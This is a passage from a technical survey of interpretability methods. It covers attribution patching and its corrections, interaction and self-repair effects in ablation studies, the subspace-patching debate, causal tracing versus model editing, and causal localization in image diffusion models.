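On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could identify bad estimates, defined as those with an error above 50%. When a bad estimate and a better one were picked at random, the bad one had the higher score 70% of the time. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 89% of the bad estimates, but it also flagged 40% of all units, and only 36% of the flagged units had bad estimates. The score worked much better when they left out the quarter of units with the smallest patches or effects.

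The correction adds the second-order term to a flagged estimate. The full Hessian would be too large to compute, but this term requires only the Hessian's product with $\delta$. Taking the gradient, multiplying it by $\delta$, and differentiating the result gives that product with one extra backward pass. On the names task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the units with a score above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. The correction raised the estimate for L4H11 from 0.174 to 0.404 and moved it from 27th to 12th place.

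On the names task in Pythia-410M, however, the patches are so large that the correction overshoots, and it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang address this by dividing the patch into several steps and applying the correction at each one. In theory, the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. With five steps, the error fell to 18%, slightly below the plain estimate's 22%.

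The one-step correction is often least effective for the most important attention heads. Zhang and Wang report that it removes 72–90% of the error for the typical head. For the five most important heads, it removed about a third of the error on names in GPT-2 small and only 5% on facts in Llama-3.1-8B.

Some of the remaining error may not come from curvature. Integrated gradients applied to one head at a time should approach the exact effect of patching that head as the number of steps increases. But on names in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. On facts in the same model, it was 64% with 10 steps. Unless the score changes very abruptly along the integration path, this suggests some mismatch between the patches and the gradient calculations. If so, the table overstates how poorly gradients predict interventions.

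Zhang and Wang also compared their correction with AtP* on Pythia-410M. The median error for attention heads was 4.4% with plain attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP* and 1.0% with the correction. For neurons before the activation function, the figures were 35.2%, 33.8% and 11.7%. But the comparison may be unfair to AtP*, because they had to write their own version. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients for components whose "activation region" changes, whereas the original blocks each layer in turn. They also list AtP* as needing the same compute as plain attribution patching, although the original needs many more backward passes.

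The choice of error measure can change whether a method appears to improve gradient estimates. GIM, which changes how the gradient passes through attention, reduced the median error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%. But it increased the error for the five most important heads on all three tasks, for example from 22% to 34% on the names task.

### RelP: changing the rules of the backward pass

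*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient that is less sensitive to local bends, rather than adding a correction. It still multiplies the change in a unit by this coefficient, which it calculates with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. These rules treat certain factors as constants during the backward pass. The forward pass stays the same, and the method still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

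The first rule treats the factor by which LayerNorm rescales the residual stream as a constant. In the earlier example, where a patch changed the stream from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, the gradient estimate for the next block's input was $(1, 1)$. With the factor fixed at 1, the estimate is $(1, 0) + (-1, 1) = (0, 1)$, which is exact because the patch does not change the length of the stream.

The second rule applies to activation functions of the form $f(x) = x \, g(x)$, such as GELU and SiLU. The gradient is $g(x) + x \, g'(x)$, but RelP uses only $g(x)$. This equals $f(x)/x$, the slope of the line from the origin to the point $(x, f(x))$. Multiplying it by $x$ gives exactly $f(x)$, the amount the function's output falls if its input is set to zero. For other replacement values, multiplying $g(x)$ by the change in input only approximates the change in output.

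The third rule is for newer models in which an MLP block multiplies two values that depend on the same input. If these values are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but gradient times input assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at this point so that the total is 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and plain attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the names task. The table shows the correlations with activation patching, first for plain attribution patching and then for RelP. Both methods require the same amount of computation.

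| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
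| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP's improvement over plain attribution patching is largest for the MLP outputs. In GPT-2 large, plain attribution patching was no better than chance, while RelP agreed closely with activation patching. For attention outputs, the plain estimates were good in most models, and in GPT-2 small they were slightly better than RelP's. RelP agreed least well in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, but it is unclear whether size is the reason because only one model of this size and one task were tested. The correlations do not show whether the estimates have the right magnitude.

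Arora and colleagues, who had developed the same method independently, applied it to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their version also treats the attention weights as constants, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not do. It is the better attribution method behind the earlier result that some 200 neurons can reproduce subject-verb agreement. To test a set of neurons $C$, Arora and colleagues set all the others to their mean values and measured the average logit difference $m$ between the right and wrong verb forms. They then calculated

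$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every neuron set to its mean. A value of 1 means that the selected neurons produce the same logit difference as the whole model. RelP reached nearly 1 with fewer neurons than integrated gradients, and with one backward pass instead of ten. This shows that the selected neurons work well together, but not that each neuron's score matches the effect of patching it.

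RelP's advantage seems to depend on the type of unit. On the circuit benchmark MIB, which uses whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP had the same average score for Llama 3.1 as plain attribution patching on the connections between these components.

Arora and colleagues also intervened on neurons with high RelP scores. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They selected 23 of the 257 neurons with high scores, sorted them into six groups by meaning, and multiplied the activations of each group by a constant. Intervening on five of the six groups changed the model's answer as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Intervening on the group for the concept of a state did not change the top answer, despite the group's high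 scores.

Changing the activation of a single neuron related to capitals switched the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. These interventions confirm that many of the selected neurons matter. But the multiplier for each group could range from −4 to 4, so some changes may have been much larger than an ablation.

### Two robot models with opposite results

Most of the evidence comes from language models that predict a single token. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) made the same comparison in two models that control robots, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Each model generates a sequence of movements from camera images and a written instruction. Like a diffusion model, it starts from random noise and refines it in steps. The output score was the error in the model's predicted refinement, measured against a recorded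 demonstration of the task.

To create pairs of inputs, Wulff and Cangelosi replaced words in the instruction with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named an object that was not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They used attribution patching on the attention output of every layer in the part of the model that generates movements, then patched a selection of these layers.

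For GR00T N1.7, the gradient estimates and the true effects had a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is not significantly different from zero. The most striking errors were in four layers of π0.5, where attribution patching predicted effects close to zero or slightly positive, but the true effects were strongly negative. Restoring the original activations in these layers reduced the error considerably, but a researcher relying on the gradients would have concluded that it made almost no difference.

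The estimates here were too high, which must be due to how the network responds to the patch, not to the curvature of the output score. The score is an error measure that curves upwards, like a bowl, so a straight-line estimate from any point would be too low if the rest of the network were linear.

Excluding the reversed directions raised the correlation for π0.5 only to 0.097, so they were not the only problem. The rank correlation rose from 0.097 to 0.251, which means the estimates ordered the layers somewhat better but still gave a poor idea of how large the effects were. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that errors build up when many non-linear layers lie between the patch and the output. This does not explain why GR00T N1.7 was so much easier to predict. The two models feed the instruction into the movement generator in different ways, but they also differ in many other respects. Good agreement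 in one model does not guarantee good agreement in a similar one, so it is worth testing a sample of units by patching in each new model.

### Learning from interventions

A small sample of patches can also improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang's *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* introduces Guided-AP. According to the paper, this method learns the systematic errors of attribution patching from a few units that the researcher has patched, and uses them to correct the estimates for the others, on the same prompt and on new ones. For example, if the estimates for the patched heads were consistently half the true effects, the researcher could double the rest. This only helps with errors that many units share, so an unusual case could still go unnoticed.

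Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, go further and learn all the scores from interventions on many units at once. Every unit $i$ starts with a score $s_i$ of 0. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$ of units to keep and gives every unit a weight between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $c_k$ is the constant that makes the weights add up to $k$. Each unit's value then becomes a mixture of $\alpha_i$ parts of its normal value and $1 - \alpha_i$ parts of its value on the second prompt. The method runs the model with these mixtures, measures how well it still gives the original answer, and uses the gradient to adjust the scores. A larger $k$ increases every weight, so the sets of important units are nested inside each other like Russian dolls.

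This method's first adjustment is equivalent to attribution patching with the gradient taken in the partly patched model. Averaged over all values of $k$, it is equivalent to integrated gradients. The method differs from these simpler ones in its later steps, which make the scores depend on what the model does when many other units are already patched.

On the official MIB leaderboard, Matryoshka attribution had an average score of 5.6, while the next best method had 1.95. The score averages the faithfulness of circuits of different sizes, so circuits that exactly matched the whole model would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the whole model does, probably because they leave out units that work against it. Such circuits are useful for finding units that support an answer, but they do not describe the model's normal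 behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit, so they propose another measure that counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits.

Ordinary patching of one unit at a time did significantly worse than Matryoshka attribution at selecting circuits. Patching one unit shows what it does while all the others are intact, but testing a small circuit means patching most of the others too. A gradient method that agreed perfectly with single-unit patching would have the same weakness.

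## What a measured intervention effect does and does not show

If switching off a unit changes the output, the unit had an effect under the conditions of that experiment. Researchers often want to conclude more, for example that the unit produced the output in the ordinary run, or that a unit with no measured effect played no part. Such conclusions can be wrong even if the measurement is exact, because they also depend on what the other units were doing, how later layers respond to the change, and whether the altered network is in a state it could normally reach.

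### A spare part and a joint requirement

Suppose a score depends on two hidden units, $u_1$ and $u_2$, which both have the value 1, and ablation sets a unit to 0. In one network the score is $\min(1, u_1 + u_2)$, and in another it is $u_1 u_2$. In both networks, the score is 1 when neither unit is ablated and 0 when both are.

| | $\min(1, u_1 + u_2)$ | $u_1 u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when either unit is ablated alone | 0 | 1 |
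| Fall in score when both are ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, for each unit | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, for each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the minimum example, either unit can produce the full score without the other, so ablating one at a time makes both look unimportant. In the product example, the score requires both units, so each single ablation removes the whole score of 1, and the two effects add up to 2.

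Integrated gradients do not show this difference. Along the path from the baseline, both units have the same value $\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 1. In the minimum example, the slope for each unit is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards. In the product example, it is $\alpha$, so the average is 0.5 in both cases. This is a reasonable way to divide the total between two interchangeable units, but it would not help someone who wants to remove the behaviour, because they would have to switch off both units in the minimum example and only one in the product example.

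In the minimum example, the only ablation that shows the score depends on the two units is switching off both together. Gradient times input exactly matches the single-unit ablations, so a more accurate gradient estimate would not reveal this dependence either.

### Interaction effects in activation patching

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same problem affects activation patching in transformers. A patched component, such as an attention head, adds its output to the residual stream. The stream also carries information that bypasses the component, from earlier layers and from other heads in the same layer. Later layers process the sum, so the effect of changing the component can depend on this other information.

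Let $Y(a)$ be the score on the clean prompt and $Y(a')$ the score on the corrupted one. Let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the score on the clean prompt with component $M$ set to its corrupted value, and $Y(a', M(a))$ the reverse. Noising measures $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$, and denoising measures $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

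This gives $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ in the minimum example, because each unit matters only when the other is off, and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ in the product example, because each unit matters only when the other is on.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved a limit on the size of the interaction. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the component between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass, and $\Psi$ the smooth function that later layers apply to the residual stream, then

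$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H} \, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|.$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four runs, and the maximum is over the same region. The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass does not change, or if their effects are additive. It is usually small when the two prompts are very similar.

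The error of attribution patching and the interaction both come from curvature. The error depends on how the score's slope with respect to the component changes as the component itself moves, while the interaction depends on how that slope changes as the bypass moves. In the product example, the score is linear in $u_1$ when $u_2$ is fixed, so the gradient predicts the effect of the ablation exactly, even though the interaction is as large as that effect.

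In GPT-2 small, the size of the interaction depended on the prompts. For subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the names task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used different names and repeated none of them. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for prompts with different, unrepeated names was only 0.15. In 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, every interaction was practically zero, so tests on such networks can miss the problem.

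In GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9) copies the right name into the answer. Restoring it in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in a clean run, called noising, lowered the difference by only 0.294, the 12th largest effect. Four backup heads that behave similarly ranked between 4th and 12th when restored, but between 15th and 128th when corrupted. A researcher who ranked heads by noising could easily overlook these backup heads.

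Denoising leaves out the interaction, but it misses other heads, so it is not simply the better measure. Nine heads help to detect that a name occurs twice and pass this information on. Noising ranked all nine in the top 26, while denoising ranked only one of them there. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads has little effect while the rest of the mechanism is inactive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction as a finding in its own right.

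However, the interaction does not show which other units are involved. The four backup heads had negative interactions, but three of them had about the same effect whether or not the main name-copying heads were working, so a negative interaction does not show that a head stands in for those heads. Another backup head, L10H2, had an interaction close to zero, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main heads were ablated. Finding such relationships requires ablating units in groups.

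Ablating a group of units can have a very different effect from ablating only some of its members. An earlier study of the names task had identified a circuit of 26 heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with values from the corrupted prompt, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit contribute 1.44 to the right answer while the circuit is intact, but once it is ablated they push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. Whether these heads help or harm therefore depends on the state of the circuit.

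The effect of ablating a group is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more members. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million such interactions, and researchers can test only a few of the subsets. An explanation that assigns one number to each unit leaves out these interactions, which matters unless they are small.

### Self-repair after an ablation

Both units in the minimum example are active all the time. A network can also contain a part that changes its behaviour only when another part fails. Similarly, a house with a backup generator keeps its lights on during a power cut, but this does not show that the mains were not powering them before.

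In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs it had produced on other prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with every other layer held at its normal output. The total effect is how much that logit falls when later layers can respond to the ablation.

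For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer should also harm the layers that depend on it. In one example, the attention block in layer 20 contributed much more than usual after the attention block in layer 18 was ablated. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. If that layer had contributed 1 to the logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

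A simplified model from the paper shows that the two responses have different implications. Let a unit $x$ normally have the value $u$, and let the output be $y = x + f$, where $f$ is a later layer's contribution.

- With erasure, $f = -x$. The output is always 0, so the unit's contribution never reaches it.
- With self-repair, $f$ is 0 as long as $x = u$ and becomes $u$ if $x$ changes. The output is always $u$, and in the normal run the unit supplies all of it.

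Setting a unit's activation $x$ to 0 can leave the output unchanged either because a later layer always cancels the unit's contribution, or because another component takes over a function that the unit normally performs alone. Ablation alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

Measuring the direct effect would reveal the unit's role in the self-repair case. But the direct effect leaves out everything a unit does through later layers. Early layers in the model had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Researchers need both measures, and should also record which later layers change after an ablation.

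An earlier explanation for self-repair was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages the network to develop backups. Dropout cannot be the only cause, because this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes damage parts of a network by accident, which would have a similar effect. They ablated whole layers in a single model, so the 70% figure may not apply to individual heads or neurons.

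### States that the model never reaches

Self-repair is puzzling partly because a model never has a layer missing in ordinary use. Many interventions put the model in similarly unfamiliar states. Its response shows how the network behaves in those states, but may not reveal anything about how it normally works.

Copying a unit's value from one real run into another can still produce a combination of values that does not occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two units whose natural values fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives $(1, 0)$ and another gives $(0, 1)$. Copying the value of one unit between these runs can produce $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc because it lies about 1.41 from the centre. With enough such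 copies, this happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. In such a box, every value of one unit can occur with every value of the other. Besserve and colleagues called this condition modularity in their work on swapping units between images.

Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention on language models and found that the altered activations differed measurably from natural ones, even for methods that changed the model's behaviour as intended.

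They also constructed a network in which such a difference leads to a wrong conclusion. Four values feed three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and the network chooses class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

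| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B: $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B: $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds both times, but in one case the score comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output might conclude that the patch had used the normal route to A. Replacing a unit's value with a mean can also create an unnatural state. The average A activation, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, gives a score of 0, so the network would classify it as B.

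A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a signal from the surrounding context. On natural inputs, the network never outputs C if this signal is below 1. After the patch that activates unit 3, it outputs A if the signal is below 0.75 and C if the signal is above 0.75. A test that used only signals below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

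An intervention that creates an unnatural state need not be rejected. Some changes lie in directions that have no effect on later layers, so they cannot affect the output. Others change the size of a value when only its sign matters. Grant and colleagues argue that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim being made. An unusual combination of values may be harmless if the claim is that a direction controls the output, but not if the claim is about which units carry out the computation.

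To reduce the problem, they add a penalty to the search for a direction to patch, which draws the patched activations towards the average of natural activations that represent the same thing. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. In small artificial tasks, the penalty also made the directions work better on classes left out of the search. Staying closer to natural values lowers the risk of activating a hidden route but does not rule it out, and no general method yet distinguishes harmful departures from harmless ones. Checking which units become active after a patch, as in the table, is a simple precaution.

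### Patching a direction that the model may not use

Researchers often patch a direction in activation space instead of a whole component. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as intended when patched. This effect does not by itself show that the model stores the relevant information along that direction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong. Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

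$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3.$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The unit $h_2$ is connected to the output but is always 0. Only $h_3$ transmits the input to the output. If the input is 1 and a researcher patches the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with input 5, the hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. The patch makes $h_2$ nonzero because $h_1$ differs between the two runs. Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely would give $(5, 0, 1)$ and leave the output at 1.

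Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the names task. They used DAS to search for a direction that represents which name comes first and measured how much patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% would leave no preference on average.

| What they patched | MLP block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
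| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP block, the disconnected part is the part that the block's output weights map to zero. Many directions are mapped to zero, because the block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions. If the model really uses the direction, removing the disconnected part should make no difference, but most of the effect disappeared. For the residual stream, the disconnected part is what the main name-copying heads do not read, and removing it changed little.

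In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They see the results as facts about the geometry of distributed representations, and argue that the test would reject good explanations too. In the copying network, they apply the test to $h_3$, the direction that clearly carries the signal. Removing the part that has no effect on the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this vector from 5 to 1 gives an output of only 1.8.

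However, this result depends on the length of the remaining vector, which the patching formula assumes is 1. With the vector rescaled to that length, the patch gives the full output of 5, so $h_3$ passes the test. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the single output. The copying network therefore shows that the test can miss bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones. A shortened vector does not explain the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% in GPT-2, because the original code rescales the vector.

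Wu and colleagues also question whether DAS found anything in the MLP block. Patching the direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, whereas successful uses of DAS often reach much higher rates. They add that a 50% reduction in preference could mean a negligible change in probability, from 0.505 to 0.5025. This criticism of the measure is fair, but GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on this task. A 46.7% reduction would lower that to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change for a single component even if the answer stays the same.

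Their criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is more convincing. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only insert the other answer, and it would probably not work for other facts. The experiment on names does not have this weakness, because it used new names and sentences for testing.

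The two groups still disagree about what makes an explanation true. Makelov and colleagues concede that the hidden layer of the copying network can be rotated so that the illusory direction carries the signal. They also accept that the MLP block in GPT-2 might contain two real signals that cancel, but they consider this unlikely because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones. This suggests that such directions exist whether or not the block has learned anything about the task. A successful patch therefore shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the model normally uses it. Both groups found a much more effective direction in the residual stream, which is a safer place to search because all information at a given position must pass through it.

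### Finding a fact and editing it

If an intervention shows where a model stores a fact, editing the model there should be the best way to change that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt, restores the normal activations in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single MLP block.

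Tracing did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, where these edits are usually made, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures alone may exaggerate the mismatch. The edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain. Tracing never explained more than a further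 3.2%. The relationship was closest when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is almost the same task as tracing.

The subspace illusion offers one explanation for how an edit can succeed even in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on one direction in the MLP block's activations. When they removed the part of that direction that the output weights ignore, the intervention lost almost all of its effect. An edit can thus work by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

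The results refute the assumption that the layer with the strongest tracing effect is the best one to edit. They also cast doubt on a common way of confirming that a fact is stored in a particular layer, which is to edit that layer and see whether the answer changes. If the same edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact is stored there.

The results of Hase and colleagues do not refute causal tracing as a way of finding which activations carry information about a fact during a run. Tracing tests which activations are enough to restore an answer, while editing tests which weights can override it. Hase and colleagues note that tracing was a useful guide to which word to target, since edits work better on average at the last token of the subject. Their experiments cover short factual prompts and two models, so tracing might be a better guide to editing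 other kinds of behaviour. Anyone choosing a layer to edit should try edits at several layers and compare the results, including the effects on related facts.

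## Layers, weights and attention maps in image diffusion models

When a diffusion model generates an image of a church, researchers can attribute the church to a layer, to individual weights, or to the attention between parts of the image and the word "church". These attributions can seem to contradict each other even when each is correct.

Much of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available models, each with three main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A network called a UNet then removes noise from a compressed image over many steps, and a decoder expands the result into a full picture. Inside the UNet, cross-attention layers bring in information from the prompt, self-attention layers move information between parts of the image, and convolutional blocks process each small area.

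Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *DreamReader* that researchers can intervene on any of these parts at any denoising step, and so have many more options than with a language model.

### Effects that enter early and persist

Let $z_t$ be the noisy image with $t$ steps still to go, and $u_t$ the value of a hidden unit during the next step. The finished image is $z_0$. By the chain rule, the gradient of an output score $s$ with respect to $u_t$ is

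$$\frac{ds}{du_t} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial z_0} \cdot \frac{dz_0}{dz_1} \cdot \frac{dz_1}{dz_2} \cdots \frac{dz_{t-2}}{dz_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial u_t}.$$

A change made with 50 denoising steps to go passes through 49 more runs of the network, and each run can amplify it, preserve it or cancel it. A unit can cause an object to appear even if it does nothing in the last 40 steps. A unit that is active on the object in the last step may only be responding to something already in the image.

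*Meltdown* (2026) applied activation patching to a diffusion transformer that reconstructs 3D shapes from sets of points. It patched 19 activations in each of 32 blocks at each of 8 steps, or 4,864 patches for each random seed. Patching the output of cross-attention rescued a failed reconstruction of a sphere at only one combination of block and step. After that point, patching the residual stream worked equally well throughout the next 28 blocks, because the decisive information had already entered and the residual stream carried it forward.

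In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested how the timing of an intervention changes its effect in FLUX.1[schnell], an image model that needs only four steps. They found features that represent "cat" in the part of the network that processes the prompt, and multiplied the features' activations by −30. This removed the cat from 72.2% of 36 images when done in the first two steps, but never when done in the last two. The features would have seemed irrelevant if the experiment had covered only the late steps.

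### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. They added random noise to the vectors for words such as "Van Gogh", which removed the style from the image (the corrupted run). They then repeated this run, but at every denoising step they copied in one layer's activations from a run with the original vectors (the clean run). They counted the layer as causal if this restored run brought the style back.

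The output score was the CLIP-Score, which measures how well an image matches a caption. It comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The effect of restoring layer $a$ is

$$\text{effect}(a) = |\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{restored}(a)}, c) - \text{CLIP}(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)|,$$

where $c$ is the original caption. To decide how high a score had to be for a layer to count as causal, Basu and colleagues asked people to judge restored images for ten prompts per attribute. This avoids rating every image by hand, but the results inherit CLIP's mistakes. Stable Diffusion's own text encoder also comes from a CLIP model, so the two may share blind spots.

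Causal layers were spread across many parts of the 70-layer UNet, most densely in the later part, which enlarges the image again. They differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions, and a cross-attention layer in the middle was causal only for actions. Most cross-attention layers were not causal, although they take the prompt as input.

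The UNet may still use what cross-attention supplies. When one cross-attention layer receives its clean values, all the others still receive the corrupted prompt, so restoring one layer will not bring back a style that requires several. A self-attention or convolutional layer processes the image itself, so its clean activations can contain style that other layers have already added. Copying them in at every step may supply much of the finished result. Basu and colleagues also added noise to the whole prompt, and copying in clean activations at some layers still nearly restored the original image. These layers can carry the attribute, but the experiment does not show that they introduced it.

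The result was much simpler in the text encoder, where only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the corrupted words, was causal for all four attributes. This is probably because later tokens attend to that position, so by a later layer they already carry the corrupted information and repairing a single position no longer helps.

Changing the output weights of the first self-attention layer, which tracing had identified, could replace one concept with another. The same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers did not have the intended effect. Tracing therefore predicted where an edit would work, unlike in Hase and colleagues' study of language models.

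### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Only some models have the single location in the text encoder. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found it in two versions of Stable Diffusion, but not in the larger SD-XL or in another image model, DeepFloyd. SD-XL combines two text encoders, so restoring one layer in one of them may leave the other's corrupted output in place. DeepFloyd uses a different type of encoder. About 5% of the layers in SD-XL's UNet were causal, and DeepFloyd's UNet had no strongly causal layers.

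LocoGen gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while the chosen ones receive "a house in the style of a painting". If the Van Gogh style disappears, the chosen layers control it. Testing only neighbouring layers makes the search manageable. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 54,740 possible sets of three but only 68 sets of three neighbours.

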